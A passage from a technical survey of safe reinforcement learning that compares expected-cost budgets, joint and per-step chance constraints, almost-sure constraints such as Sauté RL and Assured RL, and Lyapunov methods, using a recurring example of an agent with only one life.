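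Budgets are easy to combine, since each new cost adds one inequality to the linear programme. Chow and colleagues add that in many applications safety is more naturally defined over a whole run than for each state and action. Making safety a separate constraint also keeps the agent from accepting more danger for a better chance of completing the task. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must reach a target and avoid an unsafe state. One action is always safe, but the action with the best chance of achieving both goals together enters the unsafe state 40 percent of the time. A budget below 0.4 for unsafe visits would rule out always taking that action. But the paper also argues that discounted costs have limited power to express requirements about time, and "never enter this state" is such a requirement.

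### One life and an average over many

If death has an undiscounted cost of 1, each run costs either 0 or 1, and an expected-cost budget of 0.1 allows one run in ten to end in death. This is a sensible way for the owner of a thousand delivery robots to plan for replacements. But an agent that exists only once has a single run, and if it dies, it isn't compensated by hypothetical runs in which it would have survived.

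Costs that build up gradually average out in the same way. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with a cost limit of 4. Two routes each have a cost of 5 and a reward of 8, and a third has a cost of 3 and a reward of 3. An agent that chooses with equal probability between a cost-5 route and the cost-3 route has an average cost of 4, so it satisfies the expected-cost constraint even though half its runs exceed the limit.

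The expected cost is also averaged over starting states. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) criticises the CMDP because a policy can satisfy the constraint while remaining unsafe from particular states. If nine starts in ten carry no danger, a budget of 0.1 allows the agent to die every time from the tenth, even if it knows that is where it started.

A discounted budget also does not determine when the agent dies. At d = 0.1 in the residual version, the agent could work in about a tenth of its steps, chosen at random, as before. It could instead randomize once, at the start, working for life with probability 0.185 and guarding for life otherwise. Or it could work for ten steps, work on the eleventh with probability 0.18, and guard from then on. All three policies have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same death cost of 0.1 and the same value of 25.4. Their chances of surviving 1,000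 steps are 33, 74 and 82 percent, respectively.

The policy that works first and guards later is safe only if the agent remembers that it has spent its budget. If it survives the ten steps and then solves the problem again with a fresh budget of 0.1, it may work for ten more. If it replans in this way at every step, it works until it dies, at an expected cost of 0.4975, even though each new plan stays within the budget. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) identifies a related difficulty with constraints on expected frequencies. The only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Constraints on each individual run avoid this problem.

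The budget does not include deaths that occur while the agent is learning. Wagener and colleagues point out that the usual primal-dual methods for CMDPs, which adjust the policy and the multiplier together, do not guarantee safety during training, and Chow and colleagues note that the policies tried during training may break the constraint. The linear programme avoids trial runs, but it needs the true transition probabilities, including those for hazards that an agent with one life cannot learn from its own experience.

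## Chance constraints: a cap on the probability of failure

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any failure, whereas an expected-cost budget limits how much failure a policy incurs on average. The designer chooses a period and a number δ, and the agent may follow any policy that fails within that period with probability at most δ.

### One limit for the whole run or one for each step

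Write F for the fatal states, as before, and T for the last step of the period. The *joint* chance constraint is

P( s(t) ∈ F for some t ≤ T ) ≤ δ

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy that meets this condition (1 − δ)-safe. They prefer this condition to a budget on cumulative cost because a budget allows violations as long as the total stays low, and in autonomous driving even one collision is unacceptable.

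A *per-step* chance constraint requires P(s(t) ∈ F) ≤ δ separately at each step. If the agent can leave the failure states, this is much weaker than a joint constraint with the same δ. A machine that overheats with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the past, meets a per-step limit of 0.01 but has a 63 percent chance of overheating at least once in 100 steps. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note that per-step limits are popular for tasks with no end because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so no joint limit below 1 can be met. For tasks of fixed length, they consider the joint constraint more meaningful.

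When the fatal state is absorbing, the per-step and joint constraints are equivalent. An agent that is dead at step 50 is still dead at step 100, so the probability of being dead never falls, and limiting it at step T also limits the probability of dying at any step up to T. A limit on the hazard, which is the probability of dying at a step given survival so far, is different. A hazard cap of 0.01 lets the agent in the three-action example work until it dies. A specification that reads "failure probability at most 0.01 at each step" could refer to either the probability of being dead or the hazard, so a designer has to check which one the algorithm limits.

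### The union bound

The joint probability depends on the whole run, whereas most algorithms add up costs step by step. The union bound, or Boole's inequality, connects them. Let u(t) be 1 if the agent is in F at step t and 0 otherwise. In a run with a failure, at least one u(t) is 1, so their sum is at least 1. In a run without one, the sum is 0. Taking expectations gives

P( s(t) ∈ F for some t ≤ T ) ≤ Σ P( s(t) ∈ F )

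The right-hand side is an ordinary additive cost, and any policy that keeps it at or below δ satisfies the joint constraint.

The bound is loose when a failed run spends many steps in F, as a dead agent does. In the residual-hazard version, an agent that always guards has a 0.095 probability of dying within 1,000 steps, but the sum is 48.4, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

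The sum can also rank policies in the wrong order. Schmid and colleagues compare two policies over three steps. The first has a 0.1 probability of becoming unsafe at the first step, and the second has a 0.2 probability of becoming unsafe at the last. With a penalty of λ for each unsafe step, the expected penalty is 0.3λ for the first policy and 0.2λ for the second. If the policies are otherwise equally good, the algorithm selects the second, more dangerous policy however large λ is.

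For an absorbing state, the remedy is to assign a single undiscounted cost on arrival, as already described for expected-cost budgets. The agent can arrive only once, so the probabilities of arriving at each step add up to exactly the probability of failure. A joint chance constraint on the agent's own death is therefore an expected-cost constraint, and it poses the same difficulty for an agent that has only one life. The main methods differ in how they enforce the constraint and what information they require.

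### Learning from runs that stay safe

Policy-gradient methods represent a policy by adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and change them in the direction that increases expected reward. To do the same for safety, an algorithm needs the gradient of the joint probability. Chen and colleagues derived what they believe is the first explicit expression for it:

∇ P(no failure) = E[ G × Σ ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t)) ]

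G is 1 if every state in the episode is safe and 0 otherwise. Each term in the sum is the direction that makes the action taken at step t more likely. The algorithm runs an episode and, if it stayed safe throughout, makes the actions in it more likely. It multiplies this adjustment by a fixed weight λ and adds the usual adjustment for reward.

Chen and colleagues tested the agent on a navigation task on a 10-by-10 map with five round obstacles. After 40,000 training episodes with λ = 6, it could steer around the obstacles to its goal. They then varied λ from 0.5 to 14, with up to 2 million episodes of training, and estimated safety from 1,000 test episodes at each setting. Larger values of λ gave safer policies with less reward. The designer has to find a λ that achieves the desired δ, because this procedure does not set δ directly.

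An unsafe episode has G = 0, so it contributes nothing to the safety gradient. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this slows learning, and with a fatal state learning can nearly stop. In the three-action example, an agent that almost always works survives 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 episodes, and only the episodes it survives contribute to the gradient. The method also assumes that the agent gets another episode after each death.

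### Recording whether the run has already failed

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, dynamic programming can find the best policy by working backwards from the final step. But the safety of a run depends on all its past states, and dynamic programming chooses each action using only the current state. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a single bit to the state, like Chow and colleagues' marker for a first visit to a hazard. The bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 if the agent leaves the safe set, so its expected value at the end is the probability of a safe run. If the fatal state is absorbing, the bit is unnecessary because the current state already shows whether the agent has entered it.

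The algorithm then has three steps:

1. For a fixed λ, it finds the policy that minimises expected cost minus a bonus of λ for ending with the bit at 1.
2. It raises λ if that policy is not safe enough and lowers it otherwise, halving the range of possible values each time.
3. It takes the two policies at the ends of the remaining range, one slightly too risky and one safe enough, and mixes them so that the average safety is exactly the required level.

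The agent draws one of the two policies at random before the first step and keeps it for the whole run. If the policies have safety probabilities of 0.50 and 0.95 and the requirement is 0.90, the agent must draw the safer one with probability 8/9. The constraint then holds on average, but one agent in nine has an even chance of failure. In practice the search usually brings the two policies closer together, though the constraint doesn't require this.

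Schmid and colleagues compared their method with Ono and colleagues' earlier method, which uses the union bound. In the first test, a simulated vehicle had to stay close to a central point for 20 steps while avoiding a restricted area with probability 0.9. The new method had an average cost of 7,260, against 7,580 for the old one. The difference was larger in the second test, where the lowest-cost states were unsafe. When the required probability of safety was 0.6, the new method had a cost of 4,122, against 5,822 for the old one.

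The third test comes closest to a fatal state. A fishery has to catch as much as possible in 100 steps while keeping, with probability 0.75, at least 13 units of fish in the water throughout. Below 13 units the stock almost never recovers, even if fishing stops. The union bound is so loose here that no policy satisfies it, so for comparison Schmid and colleagues kept its repeated penalties but adjusted λ until the true probability of staying safe was 75 percent. The resulting policy caught 121.69 units. Their own method caught 130.13, partly by fishing out whatever was left once the stock was in serious danger. The policy with repeated penalties deliberately crashed the stock, but only near the end.

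After the vehicle entered the restricted area once, it stopped trying to leave, because the bit was already 0 and staying could not lower it. A dead agent makes no further choices. But if F also includes injuries to bystanders, which the agent can cause more than once, counting only the first failure leaves the agent with no reason to avoid a second injury.

### Carrying the remaining risk forward

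A *shield* is a program that restricts the agent to actions that keep it within a safety requirement. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) built a shield for a joint constraint with no time limit or discount, under which the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state must be at most p.

They first compute β(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever failing from each state s. It equals 1 in unsafe states and elsewhere satisfies

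β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

The usual method of solving this equation approaches β from below, so stopping early would understate the danger. The shield therefore uses algorithms that give an upper bound on β. The agent then tracks a risk level q, the probability of failure still permitted from its current state, which starts at p. With each action, the agent also chooses a new risk level for every state it might reach. The average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed q, and none may be lower than the bound on β for that state. For example, an agent at q = 0.05 that is equally likely to reach either of two states can assign 0.05 to both, or 0.1 to one and 0 to the other if that other state can be made completely safe.

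Because the risk level is part of the state, the agent cannot reset its allowed risk by replanning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the current state and risk level respects the limit p, including the policies the agent tries during training. They also prove that with the exact β, the best policy under the shield is the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

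The shield was tested on a data buffer, grid worlds and a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states, with the failure probability capped at values from 0.001 to 0.05. In one grid world, the agent had to reach the far side of a lava field, and each move had a 0.04 probability of going in a different, random direction. PPO, an ordinary learning algorithm, went straight ahead, while the shielded version found a bridge. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment, and it obtained more reward than two standard algorithms for constrained problems.

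The guarantee holds only if the designer knows every transition probability that affects safety. If the agent estimates these probabilities from its own experience, it tends to underestimate the hazard because it has only seen what it survived, and the true risk may exceed p. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends shielding to unknown environments by learning a backup policy that minimises the probability of failure. The agent may take its preferred action at step t only if the probability of failure, assuming the backup policy takes over afterwards, is below a threshold ε(t). Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The thresholds must add up to no more than the total permitted risk.

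Fixing the thresholds in advance can leave some of the risk budget unused. If an agent in the avoidable-hazard version has a total budget of 0.02 spread evenly over 100 steps, its threshold is 0.0002 at each step. Working has a hazard of 0.01, so the agent can never work, although the total would allow it to work twice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' agent instead decides when to use its risk budget.

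### Certifying the limit from samples

An agent that must estimate the transition probabilities needs to know how far to trust its estimates. Lu and Yi (2026) address this in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* for a slightly different constraint, which requires the discounted total cost of a run to be at most d with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their method adds the unspent part of d to the state, rounding the initial amount down and each charge up so that the errors are on the cautious side. The probability of overspending then follows a recursion:

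q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, h + 1)

Here b is the budget left at step h and b′ is what remains after the cost of action a. At the last step, q is 1 if the agent has overspent and 0 otherwise. Because P is unknown, the method uses the worst distribution that is plausible given the samples. The resulting upper bound on the probability of overspending holds for all candidate policies at once, so the designer can use the same samples to choose a policy and to check it.

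The test used a standard model of a 14-bus power network with a battery that could charge, discharge or idle. The probability of excessive line overload had to be at most 0.15. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the method chose the best policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.46376. Lu and Yi compared it with an approach that used an expected-cost constraint strict enough to guarantee the same limit. That approach produced no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. When given the true transition probabilities, it produced a policy whose return was only 0.00851 lower, or about 0.2 percent.

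Small values of δ require a lot of data. Lu and Yi also describe a version that learns directly from runs, then checks the result on fresh ones and returns no policy if the check fails. By their formula, checking a single limit of 0.01 with a margin of 0.005 and 95 percent confidence takes about 295,000 fresh runs. These could come from a simulator, but not from a single robot that a failure would destroy.

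The method can also permit deaths that happen late enough, because it discounts their cost. With γ = 0.99 and a single cost of 1 at death, a death at step 230 or later has a discounted cost below 0.1, so it satisfies the constraint if d is 0.1. A smaller d moves this cutoff later, but d cannot be zero, because the method subtracts a positive allowance from it at the start and the remaining budget would be negative.

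### Saving cost by failing

All methods that optimise an average over every run, including failed ones, have a defect when success has a high cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a one-step problem in which the agent has two actions. The first has no cost and always leads to failure. The second has a cost of 1 and leads to safety or failure with equal probability. The required probability of safety is 0.25.

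If the agent always takes the second action, it is safe with probability 0.5 at a cost of 1. But under the standard formulation, the only optimal policy is to choose between the two actions with equal probability, which has an average cost of 0.5 and is safe with probability exactly 0.25. A safe run costs 1 under either policy, so the lower average cost comes entirely from runs in which the agent chose the first action, which always fails.

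If failure is death, the best policy has the agent kill itself half the time to save energy, which does not benefit the agent in the runs where it survives. Schmid and colleagues give the example of an airline, for which the fuel used by a plane that crashes is irrelevant to the cost of operating safely. The standard formulation nevertheless includes crashes in its average, so a crash that uses little fuel lowers the average cost.

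Leaving failed runs out of the average would create the opposite incentive, because a policy could lower its average cost by making high-cost runs fail. Schmid and colleagues therefore give each run a weight between 0 and 1 that applies to both its cost and its contribution to the safety requirement. The optimal weight is 0 for every failed run and for safe runs above a certain cost. Those high-cost safe runs then affect neither quantity, so turning them into failures has no benefit. Computing this requires a state that records the cost so far as well as whether the run is still safe.

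In the one-step problem, this removes the advantage of deliberate failure but leaves several policies tied for best, so Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to choose the safest of them. They found no measurable ties in their larger tests. In those tests, a simulated robot had to reach a target within 15 steps with a probability of at least 0.6, using as little movement as possible. The table gives the average cost of failed and successful runs in four environments.

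| Environment | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new method | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

The standard policy's failed runs added little to the quantity being minimized, because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point and gave up. A run also counted as failed if the robot missed the deadline. When the robot did set out, it took a cautious route. The new policy failed only while attempting short cuts, which lowered the same quantity in its successful runs.

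The defect arises only when staying alive brings less reward than dying. In the three-action example, no reward is negative, so the agent gains nothing by dying on purpose. Averaging over survivors alone could even do harm there, because it would leave out the future rewards that an agent loses by dying.

### Spending the whole allowance

Even without that defect, the agent tends to use all the risk it is allowed, as it does with an expected-cost budget. Take the avoidable-hazard version with δ = 0.01 and no time limit, where always guarding is worth 20. Suppose the agent instead works once and then guards forever. It dies on the first step with probability 0.01 and is in no danger afterwards, so its probability of ever dying is exactly 0.01 and it meets the constraint. Its value is

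1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 20 = 20.60

where one factor of 0.99 is the discount and the other is the probability of surviving the first step.

No permitted policy does better. Each step of work adds 0.01 to the probability of ever dying, so the agent can work for at most one step on average. That step is worth 0.60 more than guarding if the agent takes it immediately, and less if it waits, because later rewards are discounted. The agent therefore uses its whole allowance on the first step. Under Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield, the agent's risk level would fall from 0.01 to 0 after that step, and it would have to guard from then on.

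The designer gets 3 percent more discounted reward in exchange for a 1 percent chance of losing the agent at the start. That may be a good trade for a cheap robot, but it is a bad one for an agent whose loss would do harm far greater than the value of its future reward. The constraint allows it in both cases. A designer who set δ = 0.01 to allow for accidents that nobody could prevent has in fact permitted an avoidable one.

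Lowering δ reduces the risk without changing this behaviour. At δ = 0.005, the best policy is to work on the first step with probability one half and otherwise guard, which has a value of 20.30. The agent guards from the start only at δ = 0. In the residual-hazard version, as with an undiscounted budget, no δ below 1 is feasible unless the designer sets a time limit. The protection then depends on what happens to the allowance when the time limit expires.

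## Almost-sure constraints: failure with probability zero

If the designer sets the permitted probability of failure to exactly zero, the agent has no allowance left to spend. This is an almost-sure constraint, "almost surely" being the mathematical term for "with probability one":

P( s(t) ∈ F for some t ) = 0

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue for almost-sure constraints by pointing out that a 0.99 probability of landing an aircraft safely may not be enough. The constraint applies to each run rather than to an average over many, which suits an agent that has only one run. The agent can also replan as often as it likes without being allowed any additional risk.

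When the limit on failure is zero, the formulations described so far are equivalent. A run can't contain a negative number of failures, so the average number is zero only if the probability of any failure is zero. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence to replace a limit on the whole run with the requirement that damage have probability zero at every step.

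The formulations differ again when the designer permits some damage. An almost-sure constraint then limits the total damage in every run. This is useful for scratches and dents but not for deaths, because an agent can die only once, so a limit of one death permits every policy.

### What is possible and what is likely

In a process with finitely many states and actions, a policy has a positive probability of entering F only if some finite sequence of possible transitions leads there. The constraint therefore depends only on which transitions are possible, so it rules out an action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death just as it rules out one with a 50% chance.

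In the avoidable-hazard version of the three-action example, the constraint rules out working, so the agent guards forever, as it does under a budget of zero. Its expected reward is about 30 units lower than that of an agent that always works, but it never dies.

In the residual-hazard version, every action can kill the agent, so no policy satisfies the constraint. This would still be true if the hazard of guarding fell from one in ten thousand to one in a trillion, although the agent could then last a trillion steps on average. A primal-dual method would raise its multiplier indefinitely.

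A small change to the example makes survival outweigh any reward. Suppose guarding has a hazard of one in a trillion and hiding has none. The agent must now hide forever and earn nothing, because the constraint forbids any chance of failure, however small.

### Learning which actions to exclude

*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) presents a way to learn the excluded actions from experience. After each transition, the agent receives a reward and a damage signal D, which is 1 if the transition was unsafe and 0 otherwise. From D it learns a *barrier function* B(s, a), which is 0 if the agent can take action a in state s and then avoid damage forever with probability one. Otherwise, B is −∞ and the action is excluded.

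The barrier function satisfies a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

B(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D) + max over actions a′ of B(s′, a′) ]

The logarithm is 0 after a safe transition and −∞ after an unsafe one. If any possible outcome is unsafe, the average is −∞, however unlikely that outcome is. Yoshida's survival reward also uses a logarithm, but of the survival probability, so working would incur a penalty of only about 0.01. Here the logarithm is taken before averaging, so working gets −∞.

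The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it starts with B = 0 everywhere and updates one entry after each transition:

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over actions a′ of B(s′, a′)

If a car hits a wall, the entry for its last action becomes −∞ and stays there. Once every action in a state has an entry of −∞, any action that leads to that state gets an entry of −∞ too. These entries spread backwards from the collision to the point where the car could still have braked in time.

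Ordinary reinforcement learning has to average many samples to estimate a value, but here a single bad outcome is enough to exclude an action. The algorithm never excludes a safe action, because a safe action never produces a bad outcome. But it can allow an unsafe action for a long time. An action that causes damage with probability h takes 1/h tries on average to do so, which is 100 tries for working and, in the residual version, 10,000 for guarding and 20,000 for hiding.

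The barrier does not depend on the reward, so an agent can learn the two separately or together. Castellano and colleagues combined the barrier with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. They trained 1,000 agents with a barrier and 1,000 without one to cross a maze without bumping into walls. Both groups learned the route at a similar rate. The agents with a barrier eventually stopped hitting walls, while the others continued because one step in ten was exploratory and could repeat an action already known to be bad.

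A later test used a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. Castellano and colleagues divided its positions, headings and steering commands into 28,224 combinations and let the robot learn the barrier for two million episodes. They then trained it to reach a goal. It succeeded in all 100 test runs at every stage they examined, whereas an ordinary Q-learning robot succeeded in only 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes. The comparison favours the robot with the barrier because it had already had two million episodes, many of them ending in a collision, before goal training began.

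### How many samples the barrier needs

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, prove that an agent can find the excluded actions from an estimated model that gets every probability wrong, provided it correctly identifies which transitions are possible. They assume access to a sampler, such as a simulator, that can produce a transition from any state and action on request. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, the number of samples needed for each pair of state and action is

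N ≥ (1/μ) × log(2|S|²|A| / η)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and η is the accepted probability of missing some transition.

For the avoidable version of the three-action example, with μ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, this gives 618 samples per pair. About six of the samples for working would be deaths. In the residual version, where μ = 0.00005, the number rises to about 123,500 per pair, and about 1,250 of all the samples would be deaths.

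Castellano and colleagues point out that this is often far less data than an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy. The standard number of samples needed for a nearly optimal policy grows with 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), where ε is the permitted error in value. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)³ alone is a million. The number needed to find the excluded actions does not depend on γ or ε, but it grows as the rarest transition becomes rarer. If a hazard had a probability of one in a trillion, finding those actions would take trillions of samples.

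To use the formula, the designer must also know μ or a lower bound on it. Without a lower bound, no number of safe samples can rule out a rarer hazard. The resulting policy is safe with probability one only if the sampling found every possible transition, which has a probability of at least 1 − η, and only if no hazard is rarer than the assumed minimum.

### The smallest safety budget

A machine that can take some damage before it fails needs more than a list of excluded actions, because an action may be acceptable when the machine is intact but not when any further damage would destroy it. Castellano and colleagues therefore add to the state a budget K, the number of further units of damage the agent can take. K starts at some total Δ and falls by 1 with each unit of damage.

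They then compute the minimal budget k(s, a), the smallest K with which the agent can take action a in state s and be certain never to overspend:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ d(s, a, s′) + min over actions a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

Here d(s, a, s′) is 1 if that transition can cause damage and 0 if it can't. The maximum gives the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and the minimum gives the agent's best action after that outcome.

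The equation has many solutions, because adding the same whole number to every entry of one solution gives another. To find the smallest, the algorithm sets every entry to 0 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until nothing changes. Suppose a robot must pass two doorways to reach its charger and might scrape its casing in each. The first round gives a minimal budget of 1 for each doorway. The second round raises the first doorway's budget to 2, because the robot still has the other doorway ahead, and after that the entries stay the same. A robot that can survive only one scrape must not set out, however unlikely it is to scrape both. For a robot on an endless patrol that might be scraped at any time, the minimal budget rises without limit, so no finite budget is enough.

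The agent may take any action whose minimal budget does not exceed its remaining K. If death is the only damage, the minimal budget is 0 for actions the barrier allows and 1 for those it excludes, so it gives the same information as the barrier.

Castellano and colleagues use a small example to show how an almost-sure constraint differs from an expected-cost constraint. Going left earns 1 unit of reward and causes 1 unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. With Δ = 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so it must remember the damage so far. Under a limit of 5 on the average damage, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns the same average reward but takes more than 5 units of damage in about a third of its runs.

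### Sauté RL

The budget in Sootla and colleagues' method can have any non-negative size, and an agent can use it with most existing learning algorithms. The name is short for "safety augmented". Each action has a task cost c, which the agent tries to minimise, and a safety cost l, whose discounted total must stay within a budget in every run. The agent keeps track of the remaining budget z, which starts at the full amount and changes at each step to

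z′ = (z − l(s, a)) / γₗ

where γₗ is the discount factor for safety costs. Once z falls below zero, the agent no longer incurs the ordinary task cost. It incurs a large fixed cost n at every step instead:

ĉ(s, z, a) = c(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and n if z < 0

This removes the constraint and leaves an ordinary decision process whose state includes z. Its Bellman equation is

V(s, z) = min over actions a of [ ĉ(s, z, a) + γ E V(s′, z′) ]

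The best action can now depend on how much budget is left, so the agent can become more careful as z approaches zero. Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the optimal value approaches that of a problem in which exceeding the budget has infinite cost. If some policy has a finite cost in that limiting problem, the optimal policy for that problem also solves the almost-sure problem.

The condition fails in the residual version of the three-action example. Every policy there has some chance of death, so with infinite n every policy has infinite cost. The agent then has no reason to prefer hiding to working, even though working is 200 times more dangerous. *Assured RL* instead ends the episode when no allowed action remains. A simulator can do this, but a real agent still faces the hazard whether or not its software has picked an action. With a finite n the agent can still rank its options,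 but it will accept a small enough hazard.

If γₗ were below 1, a positive budget would permit deaths that happen late enough, as it does in Lu and Yi's method. Sootla and colleagues set γₗ to 1 for their method in all their experiments, which prevents this.

They compared TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with three constrained versions of it: one with the added budget state, one with a multiplier, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The tasks included moving a robot arm past an unsafe region and driving two simulated robots to a goal beside an unsafe region. The table gives the mean safety cost per run, followed by the cost that 99 percent of runs did not exceed.

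| Method | Arm (budget 10) | Point robot (budget 20) | Car robot (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 18.15 / 19.36 | 16.18 / 55.08 | 19.88 / 68.02 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 6.44 / 14.85 | 19.21 / 55.05 | 16.65 / 64.07 |
| CPO | 9.95 / 13.18 | 17.92 / 58.04 | 16.75 / 73.00 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 / 9.12 | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.00 |

All the constrained methods kept the average within the budget, but only Sauté TRPO kept 99 percent of runs within it. Its task performance was slightly lower than without a constraint, for example 2.77 against 2.89 on the point robot's task.

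These results fall short of probability one. For the point robot, the mean cost was 0.19 and at least 99 percent of runs had no cost, so the remaining runs must have averaged about 19 or more. Sootla and colleagues report that a few runs exceeded the budget. On a simpler task, swinging up a pendulum, they found no violations in 500 test runs and describe the policies as safe with probability one. But 500 clean runs are also consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a violation rate of up to 0.6 percent. Raising n did not bring the probability of safety to one. On a double pendulum, violations became rarer as n rose from 0 to 100 but more common at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large values disrupt training.

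Jiang and colleagues object that a hard limit can be too conservative. In their example with three routes and a cost limit of 4, the hard constraint permits only the lowest-cost route, which has a reward of 3. A softer penalty gives an average reward of 4, but the agent exceeds the limit in one run in five. The higher reward justifies that risk if exceeding the limit means a late delivery, but not if it means the end of the agent.

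*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the same idea to a language model, adding a safety state that changes as the model generates its response. The paper claims the first theoretical guarantee of almost surely safe responses. However, an unsafe response does not destroy the model, so developers can keep learning from its failures.

### Learning without dying

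Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no model of its environment cannot avoid unsafe events during training. They guarantee only that the agent will take a finite expected number of unsafe actions before it has identified them all. If the agent has only one life, its first unsafe action may end it before it can identify the others.

While such an agent is alive, every entry in its barrier table is zero, including the entries for actions that can kill it. An entry becomes −∞ only when the agent dies and can no longer use the table. In the avoidable version, an agent that learned its barrier this way would treat working as allowed until working killed it, because it would have observed only outcomes it survived. The Bayesian agents underestimate their own hazard for the same reason.

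Sootla and colleagues do not address violations during training either. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with problems in which the constraint must hold almost surely during training too, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as applications where researchers have required safety at every step. Under that requirement, before the agent first tries an action that might be fatal, it needs information about that action from another source.

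A designer can supply a model, which for an almost-sure constraint only has to state which transitions are possible. The shield for a chance constraint needs every relevant probability. If the model omits a transition that can happen, the agent may die, whereas including one that can't happen only makes the agent more cautious. But if the designer lists every conceivable transition, almost any action might be fatal and no policy would satisfy the constraint. The designer therefore has to treat some remote dangers as impossible, and the agent is safe with probability one only if they are.

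In simulation, the agent can die as often as necessary, and the designer can then copy the learned barrier into the real machine. But the simulator must contain the real hazards. Castellano and colleagues note that policies learned in simulation tend to perform poorly in practice. If a robot's simulator leaves out metal fatigue, the robot won't learn to avoid it, however long it trains.

Real machines can also learn from damage they survive. If a robot can withstand several knocks, the designer can set D to 1 for each knock, so that the robot can rule out the actions that caused them before a later knock destroys it. This helps with collisions, but not with hazards that give no warning, such as a sudden electrical failure.

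The remaining option is to tolerate a small probability of failure. This makes the residual version feasible over a limited period, but it can make learning more dangerous. Under a zero-tolerance rule, one failure is enough to exclude an action. If the designer permits a failure rate of up to 1 in 10, a single failure is only weak evidence against an action, so Castellano and colleagues' algorithm tries each action repeatedly until a statistical test shows that its failure rate is too high. Making the test reject actions sooner reduced the number of unsafe tries but also discarded more actions that were safe enough.

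The tolerance also has to suit a fatal state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study on humanoid and aerial robots, assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each step in an unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each step in a safe one. Without discounting, keeping the expected total at or below zero guarantees a failure probability of at most δ from step 0 to step T. But this rule counts every step after death as another unsafe step, so, like the union bound, it is far too strict unless the designer counts death only once. With T = 1,000 in the residual version, even an agent that always hides spends about 25 steps dead on average, so no δ below 1 is feasible.

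## Lyapunov methods: certifying safety step by step

A limit on failure applies to a whole run, but the agent chooses one action at a time. A Lyapunov function turns that limit into a rule for each step. It assigns a number to each state, and the rule restricts how that number may change at the next step. If the agent follows the rule at every step, the whole run stays within the limit.

Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system settles down. Suppose a battery pack is x degrees away from its ideal temperature and the difference halves at every step, so x′ = 0.5x. The function L(x) = x² then falls to a quarter of its value at each step. A 20-degree difference, where L is 400, would destroy the pack. If the pack starts 10 degrees off, L starts at 100 and only falls, so the pack stays safe at every future step without each one having to be checked separately.

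An agent that draws power also heats the pack, so x′ = 0.5x + u, where u is the heating from its action. The agent may take any action that keeps the next value of L at or below 100. When the pack is 10 degrees too warm, it can add up to 5 degrees of heat, and at the ideal temperature it can add up to 10. The agent always has a permitted action, because it can idle (u = 0).

### Starting from a policy that meets the budget

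Chow and colleagues use the same idea to enforce an expected-cost constraint. Their L is an upper bound on the cost the agent can still expect to incur. They start with a *baseline*, a policy already known to meet the budget d, and build a non-negative function that satisfies, under the baseline,

L(s) ≥ c(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) L(s′)

in every state s, where c(s) is the cost of being in s and the sum runs over possible next states. L must also be at most d in the starting state and zero once the run is over. The agent may then switch to any policy that satisfies the same inequality with the same L.

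Any such policy meets the budget. At each step, L is at least the current cost plus the expected value of L at the next step. Applying this repeatedly to the end of the run shows that the total expected cost is at most the starting value of L, which is at most d.

The baseline's own expected cost satisfies the conditions, but using it as L would forbid any policy that is more dangerous than the baseline from some state. Chow and colleagues therefore spread the unused budget over the run by adding an allowance ε to the cost of each state. If ε is the same everywhere,

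ε = (d − expected cost of the baseline) / (expected length of a run under the baseline)

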